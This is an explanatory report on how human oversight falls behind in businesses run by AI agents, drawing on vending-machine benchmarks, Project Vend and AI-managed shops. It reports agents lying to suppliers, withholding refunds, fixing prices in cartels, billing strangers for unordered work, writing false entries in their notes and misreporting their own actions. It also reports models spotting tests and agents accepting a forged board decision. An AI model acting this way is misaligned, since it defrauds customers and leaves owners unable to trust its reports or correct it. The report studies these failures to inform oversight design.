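# Loss of human oversight in businesses run by AI agents

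## What an AI-run business is, and how human review falls behind

An AI-run business, whoever owns it, is one in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge, how to advertise and what to spend money on. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. In 2026, start-ups and research groups set up shops and online companies for agents to run with real money. Many of these businesses lost money, and many still needed people for important steps. Even so, these businesses are hard to oversee, because agents can make far more decisions in a day than their owners can review.

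Such businesses are still rare. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on talks with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. As of mid-2026, companies mostly used agents for internal work that staff or automatic tests can check, and for narrow customer-facing jobs under strict rules. Reid and colleagues could not yet tell what a flexible, highly autonomous agent that deals with the outside world would be good for, and an AI-run business depends on such agents being useful.

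### From AI tools to AI strategy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the car industry's levels for automated driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role that remains for the person. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary online shop.

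| Person's role | Who decides | In an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The owner writes an advert and asks for better wording |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work; the person can take over any task | The owner picks products while the agent builds the pages |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for preferences and expertise | The agent drafts the season's prices and asks the owner about margins |
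| Approver | The agent acts alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | The owner signs off on stock orders above $500 |
| Observer | The agent decides everything; the person can read the logs or switch it off | The agent changes what the shop sells, and the owner reads about it |

The people who build an agent choose its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues stress that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weaker one can run unattended on simple work. So a better model does not by itself remove the owner from decisions, because somebody still has to change the settings or stop checking the agent's work.

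By the definition above, a business becomes AI-run somewhere around the consultant level, and clearly is AI-run when the owner only approves or observes. Axios' *Running your AI-first business* already advises small-business owners to "design the workflow once, then only touch the exceptions". *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026) proposes a similar plan for large companies, in which people set goals and stay accountable while agents do the work within limits that determine when they must ask a person. Masad, who runs the software company Replit and sells tools for this purpose, expects every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms, to work this way by the end of 2030. The start-up Skyfall AI bought three online businesses for agents to run, but a human owner still approves the main decisions, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses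 it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). At Padelswap, an online market for padel equipment, people set the rules and agents manage the business, according to Puls Biznesu's *Ludzie stworzyli zestaw zasad i ramy zarządzania. Cały biznes prowadzą agenci AI* (2026).

The top of the scale is so far mostly an ambition. Rocketable, a holding company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, buys software firms to replace all their employees with agents. Y Combinator's *Rocketable* lists a team of two, and the founder expects to hire a few more people to build the tools.

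### The parts of an agent-run firm

An AI agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the text into actions and feeds the results back. Reid and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Any approval checkpoints are also part of the harness, so in a business run by agents, a payment goes through without a manager's sign-off unless someone has built that step into the software.

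AI agents run these businesses with ordinary tools. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven agents had an unlocked computer, web search and a browser, an email address, an account with the payment processor Stripe and a bank account with $300. Their full instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." After 72 hours, none of them had earned anything from a customer. In a test that began on November 30, 2026, the research company Andon Labs gave its agents a debit card, web hosting and the ability to start more agents. Andon Labs allowed no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Agents in both experiments bought advertising.

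A language model does not by itself retain anything between sessions, so the firm needs written memory, which is a set of files where the agent records orders, promises to customers and earlier decisions, and which it rereads before continuing. These notes are for the agent's own use, and a firm can easily have them without an audit log, which records what the agent did and why so that other people can check it later.

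In larger set-ups, a lead agent divides the work among other agents, such as one for customer service and one for advertising. Paperclip, an open-source program that Ganglani (2026) tested in *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, arranges agents like a company, with an organisation chart, goals, budgets and points at which a person must give approval. Delegation among agents makes a firm harder to inspect. Reid and colleagues point out that the reasons for a single decision may be scattered across several agents' records, with no single log containing them all. A sub-agent may also keep working after someone shuts down the lead agent that started it, unless the designers made the shutdown apply to sub-agents too.

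### Approving, watching and owning

With a human in the loop, an AI agent can prepare a $200 refund but can't pay it until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the agent pays the refund, and a person who is watching can intervene. When the person is away, refunds pile up under the first arrangement and go out unseen under the second. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for any arrangement in which people take an active part in a system's operation.

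People tend to move from approving an agent's actions to watching them. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it proceed on its own more often but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest unattended stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The interruptions suggest that these users were watching, but they had one piece of work in front of them, and an owner whose agents trade through the night is less able to watch.

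Owning a business is also different from supervising it. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, perhaps through several other companies, and may never see any of its decisions. Supervision takes time, access to records and the power to stop things. Reid and colleagues warn against a set-up in which reviewers can approve actions but have no authority to halt an agent, take away its tools or reverse what it has done. A responsible person is a named human who has the authority to stop or change the business and answers for what it does, and may or may not be the owner.

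Polsia, a platform whose AI agents run companies for customers, reached a valuation of $250 million with its founder as the only employee, according to *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026). The founder is therefore the only person on Polsia's staff who can investigate problems in its customers' companies.

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and, in practice, no person or organisation can be held responsible for it. Company law usually narrows the gap. A company has legal personality, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A customer can therefore take it to court even if no human there knew of the decision that caused the harm. This helps only if the company has money or a court can find someone behind it.

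### An invented example: 2,000 decisions a day

In a hypothetical firm, AI agents make 2,000 decisions a day, and one human reviewer needs three minutes to examine each decision properly. In eight hours the reviewer can examine 160 decisions, or 8% of the total. The firm's review capacity is the number of decisions its available staff can examine properly in a given time. Reviewing every decision would take 100 hours of work a day, or 12 to 13 full-time reviewers, which would eliminate much of the saving from using agents.

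The figure of 2,000 is plausible. Bottleneck Labs counted 27,053 tool calls by its seven agents in three days, or about 1,290 per agent per day, even though almost every agent was inactive most of the time. A tool call can be as trivial as opening a web page, so the agents made fewer business decisions than tool calls, but a firm with several busy agents could still reach 2,000.

Suppose 10 of the 2,000 decisions are faulty and the reviewer checks 160 at random. On average, the reviewer finds 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 faults a day and misses 9.2. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.92 to the tenth power, so on about 43% of days the review finds nothing, and the owner cannot tell those days from faultless ones by reading the results.

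The usual remedy is an approval threshold. An agent must ask a person before making any decision above a set limit, usually one based on money or reversibility. If the firm sends the reviewer only the 100 largest decisions each day, the review takes five hours and no very large payment leaves the firm unseen. The other 1,900 go ahead without review. At $40 each, they total $76,000 a day, or about $2.3 million in a 30-day month.

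If faults are as common among large decisions as among small ones, the top 100 contain half a fault a day on average. The reviewer could use the remaining three hours to check 60 of the other decisions at random and would find another 0.3, for a total of 0.8 again. The threshold helps the reviewer find the expensive faults, which is valuable, but 9.2 faults a day still get through.

Small faults also repeat. Reid and colleagues note that agents with the same design can all have the same flaw and so fail together. If a wrong discount rule affects 200 sales of $40 each, no single sale comes near the threshold, so a firm that used its reviewer only for large decisions would miss the fault. Random checks work well here, since about six of the 60 would show it.

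A Bottleneck Labs agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 model caused harm by billing people for small amounts. It had run into limits on outgoing email, so it switched to Stripe invoices, which Stripe emails to the customer. The agent sent strangers 50 invoices of between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. An approval threshold of $1,000 would have let all of them through, and a spending limit would not have applied because the agent was requesting money, not spending it.

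### How review fails

The invented reviewer never tires, understands every decision and sees the true facts. With real people the arithmetic gets worse.

Volume alone can weaken human review before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and suggest that firms set a maximum load per reviewer and slow or pause the agents when the queue exceeds it. Masad reports, however, that engineers at Replit wrote almost three times as much code by mid-2026 as at the start of the year, without any increase in review time, undone changes or incidents. These are a vendor's own figures. They are plausible for software, where automatic tests catch many errors and faults tend to surface quickly, but firms have no comparable test for whether an advert misleads its readers.

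Speed is a separate difficulty, because a reviewer with time to read everything may still read it too late. This weakens the human on the loop most. Bottleneck Labs halted its Qwen agent as soon as complaints about spam came in, but the invoices had already gone out. It could void the invoices but not unsend the 2,797 emails from its agents.

The reviewer may also lack the necessary expertise. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a person who approves an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's whole plan. In a firm with one owner and no staff, the same person may have to judge a database change and a tax filing within ten minutes. The skill also fades with disuse. Mitchell and colleagues discuss what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has when something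 goes wrong.

Habitual approval is the best measured of the ways human review falls behind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That proves little, since most requests are harmless, so Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An owner with money at stake might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check in place of human approval. But if the hypothetical reviewer also caught only 13.6% of the faults they were shown, they would catch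 about 0.11 a day instead of 0.8, or one every nine days.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that the AI company Perplexity shares Anthropic's worry about approval fatigue, which it regards as a core weakness, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the problem even when the reviewer isn't tired.

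Finally, the reviewer often reads only what the agents under review have written. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, or their stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions. An agent's choice of what to report can also mislead the reviewer. In Axios' picture of a well-run small firm, the month's accounts arrive with a memo on the three anomalies that need the owner's attention, and an agent picks the three. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. A report can mislead even if the agent intends no deceit. In its reasoning log, the Qwen agent described the unwanted invoices as "a legitimate sales action", and its weekly summary could have listed them as 50 customer follow-ups.

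### Four questions for every case

Businesses as different as a vending machine and a trading firm can be compared by asking what people delegated, what stayed with a person, how faults came to light, and who answered for them. How faults came to light is the best test of the review, because it shows whether the firm's own reviewer found the fault or a stranger reported it.

Bottleneck Labs let its agents choose the product, price and customers and do all the selling. It kept the power to fund the agents and to stop them. Faults came to light when recipients wrote back to complain, and when one of them started a public thread about spam from another agent, which ran on the model Grok 4.5. Bottleneck Labs itself answered for the harm by voiding every invoice, disabling the accounts and publishing the agents' full records. It was running an experiment under its own name and had no revenue to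 protect, so it had more reason to do this than an anonymous owner who needs the money.

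## An AI shopkeeper with an AI boss: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Much of what researchers know about AI-run businesses comes from experiments with vending machines. In 2024, Lukas Petersson and his co-founder at Andon Labs wanted to test whether an AI agent could keep a business going, not just answer questions about one. A whole company seemed too ambitious, so they chose a vending machine, according to a talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026). They began with a simulation. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and later that year they gave its AI shopkeeper an AI boss.

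### A simulated year of business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the simulation to test long-term coherence, the ability to stay on a task over a long period. Each step in running the machine is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated as the run went on. Backlund and Petersson also warned that an agent that succeeds at the task could use its ability to acquire capital and manage resources in harmful ways.

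Andon Labs has since replaced this test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for suppliers and orders from them by email. Goods arrive at a storage room, and the agent has tools for moving them into the machine, keeping notes and setting reminders. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms of an offer, honest ones can go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds.

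The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The instructions tell the agent that nothing else counts and that it will get no help. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

A run also gives an idea of how much the owner of a single vending machine would have to read. Over the simulated year, a model goes through 3,000 to 6,000 messages and writes 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read 60 million tokens, or around a year and a half of full-time work.

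The bank balance is much quicker to check, but *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, warns that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A run in February 2026 showed this clearly.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 did for its balance

Andon Labs instructed Claude Opus 4.6, then a new Anthropic model, to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after one year. The model finished with about $8,000 on average, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. That result would have pleased an owner who looked only at the bank balance.

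The records of the runs were less reassuring. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then did not pay it. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. Although it was also buying elsewhere, it assured one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It got 40% off, then placed only one more order with that supplier. It also cited competing quotes for crisps, but those quotes appear nowhere in the simulation's data.

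In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised its three competitors into a price cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" In the United States, managers who fix prices with competitors can go to prison. Futurism adds that the agent steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, denied this some simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

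How far this applies to a real shop is debatable. The instruction to do whatever it takes invites ruthlessness, nobody lost any money, and an honest person may bluff at poker. But real owners give similar instructions. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as they could, and one of them billed strangers for work they had not ordered. The simulation shows that an agent with a profit target may not limit its own conduct, and that the target alone gives an owner no way to notice. It can't establish how often an agent would cheat real customers.

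### Higher scores, mixed conduct

Scores have risen since then. The table gives average final balances from late September 2026 and the conduct that Andon Labs found in the records. Most of this information comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
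| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a cartel |

The model at the top of the table got there honestly, so an agent does not need to cheat to do well at this game. New models do not always behave better than their predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' tricks, apart from some price-fixing, and earned less. Its longer reasoning, rather than its honesty, may explain the lower earnings. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so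 it had to condense its own history more than twice as often. Deception returned in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model invented a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An owner who upgrades to a newer model therefore has to check its conduct again.

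Checking an agent's conduct takes more than reading its correspondence. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. The email looks like an ordinary list of soft drinks and snacks, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the purchase records, or read the model's reasoning, to see anything wrong. Grok 4.7 was easier to catch because it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

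*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an Arena game in which Andon Labs also gave the agents an email address for their "management". Every report received the same reply, which said that management had received it and might or might not act. Management never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then sold its own at $2.14. Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight. It accused Sol by email but chose not to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed and not defrauded anyone. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol wrote to management and demanded a penalty or disqualification. The inactive management restrained none of the agents, and Sol used the complaints address against a competitor. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus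 5 went on to break 11 agreements, more than any other agent in the game.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that such a result does not prove the model would act the same way in a live business. Models also increasingly recognise the test. When Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that the model had recalled details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small for wholesale prices. An agent this suspicious may treat real customers better or worse than simulated ones, and we can't tell which from its score.

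Simulated profits have not carried over to open markets either. In Andon Labs' real-money test of November and December 2026, the 15 businesses made 12 sales in total and lost about $2,740, according to the figures in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, as Faisal notes. A vending machine in an office is an easier business because customers walk past it every day.

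### Phase one: the shop that lost money

In 2025, for the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers on Slack, the company's messaging system. Claudius's email tool could not reach the outside world. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and also posed as its wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

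Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but by Anthropic's own account it did badly as a trader. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff refrigerator next to the shop.

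Customers could talk Claudius into almost any discount, and some got goods for free. One customer asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was a good point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Supervising such an agent by talking to it is difficult because the agent can fully agree with a correction and still not keep to it. Building the correction into the checkout software avoids relying on the agent to remember it.

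On March 31, 2025, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

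Claudius recovered after noticing that the date was April 1. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where the security team explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended, but admits that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been talking to people over Slack while believing it was using email.

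For an owner, the false entry in the notes is more worrying than the blazer. Claudius relied on the same notes for the shop's balances and cash forecasts, because its full history was too long for the model to process at once. Anyone using these notes to review the business would have found a calm explanation of the incident, and would have had to check with the security team to learn that it was false.

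The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius. It still thought AI middle managers were plausibly coming, since better tools and instructions could fix most of the failures.

### Phase two: three cities and Seymour Cash

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried those fixes over the following months, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the results. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius got a customer database for tracking orders and deliveries, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could now send payment links to collect money before placing an order. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it had to go to a person before each purchase.

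The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic conceded that the shop still could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

Claudius also began working with other AI agents. One, called Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other company merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic put another, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius to set targets and stop the giveaways. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and the two communicated in their own Slack channel.

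Seymour Cash required its approval for all financial decisions and prohibited margins below 50%. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported revenue so far of $2,649.20, and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25. That gap is about $64 too low, a small error, but checking the numbers was part of its job as boss.

Under Claudius's AI boss, Seymour Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but it granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of nearly 90%. Some of those requests were surely reasonable. Customers also got back some of what they lost in discounts, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

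Trading fewer discounts for more refunds was bad for the shop. On an item that cost $6 and sells for $10, a 20% discount still leaves a $2 profit, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a $6 loss. An owner who had asked for fewer discounts would have seen that target met and might have missed the refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite its AI chief executive.

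At night, supervision sometimes stopped entirely. Anthropic staff would come in to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had spent hours sending each other increasingly excited messages about "eternal transcendence" and a business pipeline on four continents. Neither agent had raised an alarm. Stricter instructions eventually stopped the exchanges.

### Why checklists did more than the boss

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes in phase two. When asked for a new product in phase one, Claudius offered a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its phase two instructions required it to look up both before replying. Prices and waiting times increased, but they were now realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy in human firms, where checklists preserve lessons from earlier mistakes.

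A checklist of this kind brings in facts from outside the model. When Claudius looks up the price of a tungsten cube, the supplier's price doesn't depend on how charming the customer has been. Seymour Cash mostly added a second opinion, and it was a weak check because it relied on what Claudius told it and ran on a model with the same tendency to please. Anthropic traces many of the shop's troubles to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

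A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that out of every 100 requests, Claudius wants to grant 10 bad ones, and that a reviewer would approve one bad request in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of Claudius's, it approves only one of those ten. But if the reviewer is another copy of the same model and finds the same arguments convincing, it may approve eight or nine. The owner, who sees two approvals on each, is then more confident than before, even though the reviewer has blocked only one or two bad requests.

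A supervisor from a different developer might help, but the Arena gives some reason for doubt, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the agents that joined Opus 4.6's cartel. Giving agents different jobs may matter more than using models from different developers. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because it had a clearly separate role, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

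This evidence comes from one shop, and Anthropic was judging its own product. Over the same months, the model, tools, instructions and team of agents all changed, and customers grew tired of haggling. Nobody ran the shop with the checklists but without the boss, so the size of each one's effect is unknown. The refund figures are harder to dismiss, because the boss was there to prevent that kind of generosity.

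### Onions, an election and a false board decision

Procedures only work for problems that somebody has foreseen. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash enthusiastically drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, under which the shop and the engineer would settle any difference from the later market price. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, a US law that bans this kind of contract. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised. The contract was worth $260, so an approval threshold of $1,000 would not have brought it to anyone's attention.

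In another case, an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator. Claudius proposed to message the unknown thieves, then offered the employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway. Because it had a boss, the agent could leave responsibility for an unlawful offer to someone else.

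Anthropic let employees vote on a name for the new AI chief executive, and one of them, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted the claim. The same employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". At this point Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the post. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour Cash.

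Claudius could act on a false claim about who was in charge because the claim reached it as text in a conversation, like everything else it received. A human shop assistant who heard that a colleague was the new chief executive would probably check with others before acting on it.

Anthropic's employees had by then spent months trying to trick Claudius, and they were losing interest. So Anthropic handed control to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested both the phase-one and phase-two set-ups in their newsroom and found several ways to get goods for free. In the trial with two agents, the reporters presented a fake board decision, and both the shopkeeper and its AI boss accepted it.

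A forged board decision is a more serious attack than a muddled election because it claims authority over the supervisor. Adding an AI board above the AI boss would force an attacker to deceive one more layer, but each layer would still judge a document by how it reads. A firm can avoid much of the problem by letting only a named person, logged in to a separate system, change who is in charge or suspend the pricing rules. A convincing document in the chat would then have no effect on either.

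### Who ran the shop

In June 2026 Andon Labs stated that people could hardly run the vending business better than its agents did. The company sells this technology, but the claim is more plausible than the newsroom trial suggests. In phase two, Anthropic found Claudius reliable with customers who dealt in good faith: it could source goods, set prices with a margin and complete sales. Most customers of an office vending machine do deal in good faith, because they just want a drink. Andon Labs also had wider experience. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and it has since opened a shop and a café in which AI agents manage human staff.

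About a month after that statement, following the Opus 5 results, the company's co-founder said that even the most advanced models could not be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision. Both statements can be true, because an agent might earn at least as much from the machine as a person would and still sign an illegal contract or obey a forged order if nobody is watching. In the newsroom trial, the agents dealt with people who wanted to defeat them, and a business open to the public will meet some people like that.

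In Project Vend, the agents decided on products, prices, discounts and replies to customers. People handled the payments and physical work, and could overrule the agents or take back control at any time. Customers exposed almost all the known faults, with the agents' conversations at night the main exception. These customers were employees of an AI company who shared Slack channels with the agent and enjoyed looking for its weaknesses. An ordinary shop's customers have no reason to report that the prices are too low. Anthropic and Andon Labs took responsibility for the shop, covering its losses, correcting its mistakes and publishing an account of them.

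## An AI manager with human staff: Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses in which AI agents manage human employees: a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. People had restocked the lab's earlier vending shop, but none of them worked under its agent. The new agents hired staff, planned their shifts and gave them instructions. Neither business has made a profit. In August, the gift shop's agent recommended dismissing an employee, and Andon Labs did so. The lab believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person.

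### Luna and Mona

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, the lab wrote in a launch post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The agent designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card (Stan, *The AI store manager fired its first human*, 2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

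SFist (2026) reports that Luna started on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accounts of the dismissal differ on which model it was using by then. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and began with about $21,000. It was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details by itself. Baristas make the coffee and get their instructions from Mona on Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a competent start in which Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

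### The accounts

In April, Luna said it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's thirteenth day, reports growing revenue, consignment deals and a new book club, but acknowledges that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper brings people in only once and would not sustain a three-year lease.

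According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше звільнив людину* (2026), the shop had lost almost $40,000 by mid-August because of doubtful business decisions. Rent probably matters as much. It was $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, and the lab had signed the lease before Luna bought anything. If the loss includes rent, even a much better buyer might have struggled. A reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

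In roughly its first four weeks, the café took $5,700, or about $200 a day, and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, much of it on one-off set-up costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Those purchases would have to average more than about $20 each to match daily sales in the spring. On many days, running Mona's model cost at least as much as the café took, not counting wages or coffee beans.

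### Eggs, candles and cameras

SFist reports that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. More serious faults followed within days. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements by Luna about its own actions, surveillance of workers, and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. It is an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which does not give the OECD's official view.

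The surveillance results partly from the design. An agent with no body needs cameras to know whether the shop is open, and the same cameras let it watch an employee for a whole shift, which few human managers have time to do. The false statements are worse for an owner who relies on the agent's reports. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, recalls local press reports from April that Luna also paid female employees less and kept ordering candles.

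Mona also had trouble with orders. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by the lab saying that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame". On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

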